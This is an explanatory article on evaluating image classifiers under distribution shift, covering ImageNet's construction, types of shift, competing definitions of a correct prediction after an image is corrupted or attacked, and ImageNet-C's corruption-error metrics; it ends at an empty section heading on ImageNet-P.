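# Testing image classifiers under distribution shift, and deciding which predictions count as correct

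## Image classifiers, test sets and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that picks the class that best describes a picture from a fixed list. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions of internal numbers to improve the network's answers on example images. The developers then test the network on images that weren't used in training. If those images come from the same sources as the training images, a good score is decent evidence that the classifier can handle more pictures of that sort. It is weaker evidence about pictures taken in fog, through a dirty lens or with a different camera. Researchers call a difference between the training images and the images a model is given in testing or use a *distribution shift*. They have built many test sets to measure the effects of such shifts, partly because classifiers are now used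 in driving and medical diagnosis, where developers can't guarantee good lighting. Anyone who builds or interprets such a test also faces the difficult question of which answer counts as correct once the picture has changed.

### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier computes one score per class for each image, so a classifier with 1,000 classes returns 1,000 scores. Sorting the scores ranks the classes, and the top class is the classifier's prediction. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives the example of a ranking with "toucan" first and "pelican" second, so the prediction is "toucan".

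To score a prediction, a tester needs something to compare it with. A *label* is the class name that the makers of a dataset have attached to an image. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of test images on which the top-ranked class is the same as the label. Write $f(x)$ for the prediction on image $x$, $y$ for the label, and $D$ for the source from which the test images come, and it is

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big).$$

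A classifier that ranks the labelled class first on 45,000 of 50,000 images has a top-1 accuracy of 90%. This measure doesn't reflect how narrowly a class ranked first, and it treats all errors equally, so mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a terrier for a teapot. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient, because an image counts as correct if its label is among the five highest-ranked classes.

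### The making of ImageNet-1k

Much of the work on distribution shift starts from ImageNet-1k, a 1,000-class portion of ImageNet. ImageNet has some 14 million images, and its classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built ImageNet-1k.

The team chose a class and then searched for pictures of it. For "whippet", they typed "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" into several image search engines, then translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker was given a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the candidate images that contained an object of that class, whatever else was in the frame.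 Several workers voted on each image, and the team kept it if a convincing majority said yes. The number of votes needed depended on the class, because people agree more quickly about whether an image shows a cat than about whether it shows a Burmese cat.

Workers never chose between classes and could only accept or reject the label that the search query had already fixed, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. They did not know what the other 999 classes were. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who sees a terrier and the name of one breed will often say yes. The procedure also gives each image exactly one label, even when it shows several objects. "Sports car" and "car wheel" are separate classes, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) note in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, but a photograph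 of a sports car usually shows its wheels too. Only the label from the search that found the photograph counts as correct under top-1 accuracy. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, however, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and put the share of wrong labels there at about 12%.

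The finished dataset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers normally test on the validation set, and "accuracy on ImageNet" nearly always means accuracy on those 50,000 images.

An annual competition made the dataset famous. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained person's top-5 error is about 5%. The organisers then ended the classification contest, but researchers still report top-1 accuracy on the validation set. Volkov and colleagues found that it was still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition in 2026.

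### Three ways for images and labels to shift

Every test image comes with a label, so a dataset is a collection of pairs. Behind it one can imagine a *joint distribution*, $P(x,y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of image $x$ and label $y$. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which the joint distribution in training differs from the one in testing:

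$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y).$$

That covers a great deal. To sort the cases, it helps to split the joint distribution into two factors, which can be done in either order:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

Here $P(x)$ describes which images appear, $P(y)$ how common each class is, $P(y\mid x)$ which label goes with a given image, and $P(x\mid y)$ what the images of a given class look like. The types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

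In *covariate shift*, the distribution of images, $P(x)$, changes, but the rule that links an image to its label, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons, where a cat is still labelled "cat". Fog, blur, odd viewpoints and changes in lighting usually count as covariate shift too. But it is an assumption that the labelling rule stays the same, and a tester who darkens a photograph and keeps its old label is making that assumption, even if nobody states it.

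Class frequencies, $P(y)$, can also change while the appearance of each class, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. This is called *label shift*, or prior probability shift. The ImageNet validation set contains as many photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked Prussian helmet) as "T-shirt", but most people's photo albums contain far more T-shirts. A classifier trained on balanced classes will therefore assign far too high a prior probability to "pickelhaube" when applied to those albums.

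The third case, *concept shift*, is a change in what a label means. The same image now has a different right answer, so $P(y\mid x)$ changes even if $P(x)$ does not. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. ImageNet has a less clear-cut example. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class in the training set contains mainly canoes, along with many kayaks and other boats, while every "canoe" in the validation set is a kayak. A photograph of a kayak may be labeled "canoe" in both sets, so the label for that image need not have changed, but the distribution of images labeled "canoe", $P(x\mid y)$, has. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also count this as concept shift in problems where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

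Real shifts often don't fit a single category, and the terms for them are inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed six names then in use for the general idea, and quoted a published definition of covariate shift that contradicted the others. Usage still varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), for instance, counts the arrival of a class that was absent from training as "label shift". The underlying distinction is still worth keeping, because some assumption about what stays fixed is unavoidable. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight and the pictures stayed the same, nobody could detect the swap from the pictures alone, and no classifier could prepare for it.

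A *standard test set* consists of images drawn in the same way as the training images, and a *shifted test set* consists of images that differ from them in a chosen or known way. The ImageNet validation set serves as the standard one, although it was drawn in only approximately the same way as the training set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) records that the validation images all come from the photo site Flickr, whereas the training images come from several sources. The validation images were also collected up to three years later. Of the 50 labelled "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. A drop in accuracy on a shifted test set is therefore measured against a baseline that already differs slightly from the training set.

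### Ordinary changes and attackers

A tester can ask how often a classifier still labels images correctly after a given kind of change, or ask the different question of whether any change of that kind would make it mislabel an image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich put the first in symbols. Take a set $C$ of *corruptions*, meaning changes computed on an existing image, such as added noise or artificial fog, and weight each corruption $c$ by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Robustness is then the average accuracy on the corrupted images:

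$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

For the second, an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the image, crafted for the particular classifier, and robustness is the accuracy that survives the most damaging choice:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

The budget $b$ keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice.

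Average-case and worst-case performance can differ widely. A classifier might recognise a certain car under 99 out of 100 equally likely patterns of camera noise. Its average score is then 99%, but an attacker who can choose the pattern will choose the one that fails, so its worst-case score is zero. In its account of earlier work, *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) notes that improving one does not reliably improve the other, and that robustness to attackers was found to be much harder to achieve. The appropriate measure depends on what the classifier will face. The average is appropriate for weather, worn lenses and poor light, where nobody is choosing the image to cause a mistake.

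### Four kinds of model

A *supervised* model learns from labeled images, usually the ImageNet training set and sometimes a larger collection as well. Examples include ResNet-50, which appears in many of the older tests, and EVA-02, which is newer and much stronger.

A *self-supervised* model is trained on unlabelled images, using tasks made from the images themselves, such as matching two crops of one photograph. It learns to tell which images are alike, so a tester can classify a new image by looking up the most similar labelled ones, as researchers do with DINOv3.

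An *image-text* model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, learns from captioned images to place images and text in a common space, where an image lies close to text that fits it. It classifies an image by picking the class whose name is closest to it in that space, so it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

A *multimodal language model* is a language model, like those behind chatbots, that accepts images as well as text. Its output is text, so evaluators have to decide which class, if any, each response matches.

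With the original ImageNet labels, Volkov and colleagues measured a top-1 accuracy of 91.3% for EVA-02, 86.5% for DINOv3, 86.7% for the best SigLIP model they tested and 72.5% for GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model from OpenAI. They left out validation images that show no ImageNet class. The GPT-5.4 figure needs the most care, because a language model's score depends heavily on how the tester turns its words into classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on 31,250 validation images. The model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when they gave it all 1,000 class names and marked any answer off the list as wrong, and 62.0% when they let it answer freely and used software to find the class name nearest in meaning.

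### A car in the dark

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) shows ImageNet photographs of cars after eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur and a change of brightness. People can easily see the cars, but ResNet-50 missed the car in three of the eight.

It is easy to agree that those three are mistakes. It is harder to agree on what counts as a mistake when a daylight photograph of a sports car, labelled "sports car", is darkened a little at a time. After the first step it could be an overcast afternoon. A few steps later the colour has gone, but the low roof and the wheels are still clear. Later only an outline remains, which most people would call a car and few would call a sports car. The outline then becomes a dark patch that could be a car, a van or a hedge, and in the last frame every pixel is black.

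The label is still "sports car" in every frame. If someone darkened all 50,000 validation images in this way, the final frames would be identical, and a deterministic classifier would give them all the same answer. That answer would match the label on 50 images, for a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%. The classifier could not decline to answer, because none of the 1,000 classes means "too dark to tell". The people who relabelled the validation set, however, could mark an image "uncertain" or "no ImageNet-1k class", according to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026).

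"Sports car" is clearly the right output for the daylight frame. What should the classifier output for the outline, the dark patch, and the final black frame?

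## What the right answer is once the image has changed

The right output for the darkened car depends on what the label describes. If it describes the car that stood in front of the camera, "sports car" is right in every frame, even the black one, because the car never changed. If it describes what a viewer can make out, the right answer changes from "sports car" to "car" to "cannot tell" as the image darkens. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers had faced the same ambiguity, and often did not state how they defined an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use.

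### Three definitions of an error

Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the changed one. Diochnos and colleagues write $h$ for the model and $c$ for a function that returns the true label of any image. Each definition compares $h(x')$, the model's prediction on the changed image, with something different.

| Definition | The model errs if | $h(x')$ is compared with | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
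| Prediction change | $h(x')\neq h(x)$ | the model's own earlier answer | prediction consistency |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x')\neq c(x)$ | the true label of the original | fixed-label accuracy |
| Error region | $h(x')\neq c(x')$ | the true label of the changed image | agreement with observers |

*Prediction consistency* is the share of images on which a model gives the same answer before and after the change, right or wrong. *Fixed-label scoring* counts a prediction as correct if it matches the label of the original image or object. *Observer-based scoring* counts it as correct if it matches what people report when they see the image the model received. People's reports are used in place of $c(x')$ because no true labelling function is available.

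If the model classified the original image correctly, then $h(x)=c(x)$, and the prediction change and corrupted instance criteria give the same result. If the change to the image does not alter its true label, then $c(x')=c(x)$, and the corrupted instance and error region criteria give the same result. All three agree when both conditions hold, as with a slightly brightened photograph of a teapot that the model had already recognised.

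If a model calls a terrier a teapot both before and after a blur, prediction change records no error. If the blur makes the model switch to "terrier", prediction change counts the improvement as an error. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out that a network can trivially satisfy this definition by always giving the same wrong answer.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives a formula that connects the measures. Write $A$ for accuracy on the originals, $A^*$ for prediction consistency and $\tilde A$ for fixed-label accuracy on the changed images. With the terms rearranged, it is

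$$\tilde A = A\,A^* + (1-A)(1-A^*).$$

With two classes, a model's prediction on the changed image matches the original label if the model was right on the original image and kept its answer, or was wrong and switched. The formula follows if the model is as likely to switch when it is right as when it is wrong. A model that is right less than half the time then loses fixed-label accuracy as it becomes more consistent. Liu states the result for any number of balanced classes, but it doesn't generally hold for more than two, because a model choosing among 1,000 classes, for example, will usually switch from one wrong answer to another.

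The definitions also give different results when the change alters the true label. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) alter an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip in four ways, all the same size when measured by the largest change to any pixel. The image still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a shift in colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of another class. A model that answers "rose hip" all four times is scored as correct each time if the label is fixed, but its answer for the fourth image is wrong.

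Diochnos and colleagues calculated how large this gap can be in a toy problem. Each input is a random string of features that are either present or absent. The true answer is "yes" only if every feature on a certain list is present, and the model applies the same rule with its own list. Robustness is the average number of features that an attacker must flip to cause an error. Suppose the true list has 2 features and the model's list has those 2 plus 18 others. The model outputs "no" for nearly every input, and changing its output to "yes" takes about 10 flips on average, so it looks robust under prediction change. Under the error-region definition, its robustness is at most 3, because the attacker only has to make both features on the true list present for the model's "no" to become wrong.

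In the toy problem $c$ is a formula, but with photographs someone has to decide what $c(x')$ means. It can't be the object in front of the camera, because $c$ takes only the pixels as input. If photographs of 1,000 different objects are all darkened to the same black frame, $c$ has to give them all the same label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) handles this by adding a "garbage class" to the true labelling for images that nobody could label.

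Measuring the error region requires new labels for the changed images. Wang and colleagues say it is typically not measurable for that reason, so they use the corrupted-instance definition. Liu also finds the error region inconvenient to work with. Large test sets need many new labels. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made more than 130,000 distorted images and collected 11,400 human judgements in the laboratory, fewer than one for every eleven images. Fixed-label accuracy needs only the original images' labels, and prediction consistency needs none.

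### A thousand blurred photographs

An invented example shows how much the choice of right answer matters. A tester heavily blurs 1,000 labelled photographs and shows them to a group of people and to a model that can output a class or "cannot tell".

| What people report | Photographs | Model gives the original label | Model gives people's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled object | 700 | 600 | 600 |
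| Another object, on which they agree | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Cannot tell | 240 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 725 |

The model also repeats the answer it gave before the blur on 670 photographs. Four scores follow:

- Fixed-label accuracy is $650/1000 = 65.0\%$.
- Prediction consistency is $670/1000 = 67.0\%$.
- Agreement with observers on the 760 photographs that people could decide is $(600+35)/760 = 83.6\%$.
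- Agreement with observers on all 1,000, with "cannot tell" as an answer like any other, is $(600+35+90)/1000 = 72.5\%$.

The 65.0% and 83.6% figures are for the same model. Most of the gap comes from the 240 photographs that people couldn't decide on. Fixed-label scoring counts 200 of them as errors, including the 90 on which the model's output matched people's, while the 83.6% figure excludes all 240. Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter definition of error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if it matches neither the old label nor the new one. By that definition, the model makes errors on 225 photographs.

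A classifier that answered exactly as people do would score 100% on both observer measures. Its fixed-label accuracy would be 70.0%, and its consistency would also be 70.0% if it had been right about every original. Diochnos and colleagues make the general point that a perfect classifier has no errors under the error-region definition but may have many under the other two.

The ranking of models can also change. A second model that gave the original label on all 1,000 photographs would have a fixed-label accuracy of 100%. It would score 70.0% on the measure that includes "cannot tell", below the 72.5% of the model in the table.

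### The case for keeping the label

If a classifier's purpose is to report on the world, the right answer stays the same when the image is degraded. A pedestrian is still there when the lens is dirty, and a system that misses the pedestrian has failed, whether or not a person would have made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise but doesn't change the patient's condition.

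Fixed labels also take little effort, and they give every laboratory the same correct answers. The assumption behind them is often sound for mild changes. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early check in which 349 people looked at original and altered handwritten digits. When less than about 14% of an image's features were altered, people classified 90% of the digits correctly, only slightly fewer than for unaltered ones.

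A machine may also detect what people can't. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) suggests that people may miss tiny pixel changes because of limits on visual acuity, resolution and sensitivity to contrast, which may have little to do with how they recognise objects. There is no reason to hold a classifier to those limits. Newer evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who distorted ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways, such as pasting stickers over them or rebuilding them from small tiles, and asked people and models to sort them into 16 broad classes. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on most distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest version of one, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

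They then trained one model on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines. Guessing among 16 classes would give about 6%, so the distorted pixels must still have carried considerable information about the class. A tester who discarded every image that people could not classify would have missed this.

It is less clear that the model recognised the objects. Li and colleagues think it likely that the retrained model relied on features people don't use, and that current models use background pixels in some of these images. A classifier that gets "boat" from the surrounding water will match the label on most photographs of boats, but may fail on a boat in a garage. Scoring against a fixed label counts "boat" as correct whether the classifier relied on the boat or the water.

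### The case for asking observers

When labels stay fixed, a tester who destroys the information in an image still marks the model down for not reporting it, although no one can reasonably require a system to recover information that is gone. The black frames are the extreme case, and the best possible score on them is easy to work out. In less extreme cases nobody knows the best possible score, so a fall from 80% to 50% as the blur gets heavier could come from a weakness in the model or from the loss of information.

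Scoring against fixed labels also rewards guessing. "Cannot tell" never matches a label, so replacing those 90 outputs in the example with random class names would not lower the model's score and might raise it by a few points. In a car or a hospital, random guesses would be worse than "cannot tell".

Other changes alter what the image shows. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how badly a network can miss them. They built a network that can also be run backwards. It turns an image into 1,000 class scores plus a long list of other numbers, which its final decision ignores. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a picture. The picture looked like the second image, yet the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. A standard ResNet-152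 had nearly the same weakness when they adjusted pixels step by step. They called this *excessive invariance*, meaning that the model's output stays the same when the image changes in ways that should alter it.

Much of the group went on to measure this with people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, took handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and looked for the smallest edit that would turn each into another digit. For an 8, their program searched the training images for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then copied over only the strokes that mattered, about 26 pixels out of 784 on average. Forty people labelled the results. On 48 of 100 altered digits, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. They agreed on the old one for 34, and reached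 no such agreement on 18. (Tramèr and colleagues later gave the first figure as 55.)

Tramèr and colleagues extended the study to edits that could shift every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model they tested had a mathematical proof that no edit of that size could change its prediction from the original label on 87% of the test digits. On 100 digits altered by the program, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees accuracy only against the original labels, many of which people no longer accepted after the edits.

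Training a network to resist attacks seems to make it agree with people less often on digits that were edited so that people now read them differently. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of these digits, while networks built to resist attacks agreed on between 8% and 27%. The researchers also trained a series of networks to withstand larger and larger edits, and agreement with people fell as the permitted edit size rose.

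Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether a change is small enough to preserve the label, so testers cannot rely on it to avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch next to two edits that are equally large by a standard measure. One adds faint random noise, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. They also prove that a distance which always ranked same-class images as closer than different-class ones would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

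MNIST is a very simple dataset, which the researchers chose because it was the only one with strongly attack-resistant models. The same problem has since been found in photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. The model scored 73.71% against the original labels. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then examined the 2,629 attacked images it had misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid, either because no object was clearly visible or because the image now seemed to show another class. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same label, which differed from the original. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy was 79.49%.

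That correction could only raise the model's score, because Bartoldson and colleagues didn't review the 7,371 attacked images on which the model had matched the original label. They assumed that people would have matched it too. If some of those images had come to look like another class, the model was excessively invariant to the change, and those predictions still count as correct in the 79.49%.

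Sometimes a model's prediction is marked wrong even though the predicted object was in the original photograph. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes a study in which people could often find the predicted class in an attacked ImageNet picture, so fixed labels understated the models' robustness. The problem in these cases is allowing only one label per image, and a tester could fix it by accepting several labels for the original.

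### Which observer

Observers differ, so "what a reasonable observer would report" is too vague on its own to be a scoring rule. Most people can't tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier even in a sharp photograph, so a typical observer would answer "terrier", which is not one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A tester can recruit dog experts or make the classes broad enough for anyone to recognize. Li and colleagues took the second approach and merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16.

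People's answers also depend on how long they can look at the image. Li and colleagues' participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 more seconds to click on an answer, which is brief for a badly distorted picture. Some of the models' advantage might disappear if people could study the image for a minute. Bartoldson and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, attacks made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had to hurry, but attacks made with networks trained for robustness could mislead people who had extra time. Diochnos and colleagues say that "I do not know" is a very plausible answer for some of the images shown to hurried viewers.

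Observers may also know things that the model doesn't. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test built on generated images, annotators saw the class name and a real example before marking each image as clearly the class, partly the class or not the class. Confirming that there is a bucket under the snow is much easier than naming it unprompted, so this procedure keeps images that a naming task would have excluded. Bartoldson and colleagues labelled the attacked images before seeing the clean versions, so the originals couldn't give the answer away. A driver knows that the dark patch is a car because it was still plainly a car a second ago.

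Finally, the tester has to decide how much agreement is enough. Tramèr and colleagues required 70%. Bartoldson and colleagues kept an image if two of their four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. In the blurred photographs example, a stricter threshold would have moved some of the 700 into the "cannot tell" row and changed both observer scores, with no change to the images or the model. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) avoids the threshold by keeping the whole spread of people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. If 60% of people say "cat" and 40% say "dog", a tester can check whether the model's scores are divided similarly.

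### A contest without doubtful images

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that avoids most of these disputes. Defenders submit a model that sorts images into birds and bicycles. Attackers may send it any picture, however far it departs from an existing photograph. The organisers therefore often have no original label to reuse, and people have to decide what each picture shows.

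At least three raters examine each image. They choose "definitely yes" for an object only if they are also confident that no other rater will say "no". The organisers accept an image only if every rater is certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also be real, fully in view and large in the frame. A defender who thinks an accepted image is ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

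The model may answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. One confident wrong answer on an accepted image breaks the defence, and a defence that remains unbroken for 90 days wins the main prize. Abstaining on an attacker's image is not penalised. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the organisers require it to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle photographs correctly.

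A rule of this kind would drop the 240 of the 1,000 blurred photographs that people couldn't decide on, and probably more, since it requires unanimity. Up to 125 confident mistakes would remain, and any one of them would fail the model. A failure under these rules is hard to attribute to a wrong label. But the rules are better suited to finding blatant errors than to measuring how performance declines, because they would exclude the half-dark frames of the car, where people begin to hesitate.

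### Matching the rule to the use

For changes that people barely notice, observers will mostly agree with the fixed labels, so it makes sense to use those labels, which take less work. With heavier changes, the choice depends on what the classifier is for.

A classifier that warns a driver or screens for disease has to be judged against what is actually there, which favours the fixed label. It should still be able to abstain. Brown and colleagues' example of a catastrophic error is a car's vision system reporting with confidence that nobody is ahead when someone is, whereas a report of uncertainty could prompt the car to slow down. A tester can record correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that wrong answers and abstentions aren't counted as the same kind of failure.

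A classifier that sorts an album or describes pictures has to label what the image shows, so observer-based scoring is the natural choice. If someone edits a goldfinch out of a photograph and puts in a pineapple, "goldfinch" is now the wrong label.

People's answers can also serve as a minimum standard, as in the title of Hu and colleagues' paper, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Under this standard, the model should correctly label the 700 blurred photographs in which people could still name the labelled object, but errors on the 240 where they couldn't tell don't count against it. The standard gives no reason to penalise the model for giving the original label on 40 of those 240, although a tester would want to know whether it used information left in the image or guessed.

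The right answer is harder to decide for the 60 photographs in which people agree on a different object. If blur makes a crouching child look like a suitcase, a classifier in a car still needs to answer "child", even if every observer would say "suitcase". But there is a good case for "suitcase" in software that describes the photograph to someone who can't see it, since that is what everyone else looking at the picture would see.

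## Altering existing images: noise, blur, weather and brightness

The easiest way to make a shifted test set is to alter images that already have labels. A program adds noise, blur or fog to each photograph and the tester keeps the original label, so this is fixed-label scoring. Each altered image can be compared with its original, so a change in the model's answer must come from the alteration and not from a different object or background. The best-known set of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Most later corruption tests either copy its design or try to fix its flaws.

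### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | poor light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | a lens out of focus, a textured window, a camera moving quickly or rushing towards the object |
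| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarged small images, file compression |

Each program has five settings, called *severities*, which control how strongly it alters the image. That makes 75 altered versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the programs include some randomness, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. The images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has a little compression damage.

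Under the test's rules, developers may train on ImageNet and any other images, and may crop, mirror or otherwise distort them, but they should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so if they do. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one kind of blur doesn't necessarily cope with other kinds, so training on the test corruptions could raise a model's score without making it better at handling new ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four spare corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

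### Corruption error and its relative version

Some corruptions are much more destructive than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise, averaged over the five severities, but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. To put them on a similar footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The *corruption error* is

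$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The average over the 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image, corrupted or not. The *relative corruption error* therefore subtracts each network's error on the clean images first:

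$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Here are two invented models on a single corruption. The columns from "Clean" to "5" hold percentage errors.

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
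| Model A | 15 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 46.8% | 61.1% |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 62 | 71.4% | 17.8% |

Model A's errors add up to 185 and AlexNet's to 395, so the ratio is $185/395=46.8\%$. The relative version uses the amount by which each error exceeds the same model's clean error. These amounts are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 45 points for model A, which add up to 110, and 17, 27, 37, 47 and 52 points for AlexNet, which add up to 180, so the relative ratio is $110/180=61.1\%$.

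Model B makes more errors than model A at every severity, yet its relative score is far better because it had much less accuracy to lose. A program that gave every image the same label would have a relative corruption error of zero. Milder versions of this happen with real networks. In Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, DenseNet-121 has a better relative score on ImageNet-C than ResNet-50 (93.2% against 98.3%), although it is less accurate on both clean and corrupted images. The relative score is therefore informative only alongside the plain corruption error.

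Both scores also use totals, which hide changes on individual images. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 clean photographs and on 720 of the altered ones. It may have lost 80 right answers and gained none, or lost 200 and gained 120. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, call these losses "harmful flips" and the gains "corrections". If $h$ and $r$ are their shares of all images, and $w$ is the share on which the model moved from one wrong answer to another, then accuracy falls by $h-r$, but the answer changes on a share $h+r+w$ of the images. Prediction consistency is one minus that sum, so reporting it alongside accuracy reveals many of the changes that accuracy alone hides.

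### What the first networks scored

These were some of the results in 2019:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images, but VGG-19 and ResNet-50 lost more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet had. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the better mCE mostly reflected better overall accuracy. That is probably somewhat too harsh on the newer networks, because AlexNet was already wrong on 43.5% of clean images and about 79% of corrupted ones, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The very large networks, such as ResNeXt-101, improved on both measures.

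Cleaning up the images first with a standard noise-removal filter made ResNet-50 perform worse, raising its mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, apparently because the filter also erased fine detail from images that had no noise. Evening out the contrast lowered the mCE slightly, to 74.5%. Training on ordinary photographs together with copies repainted in the styles of other pictures lowered it further, to 69.3%.

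### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

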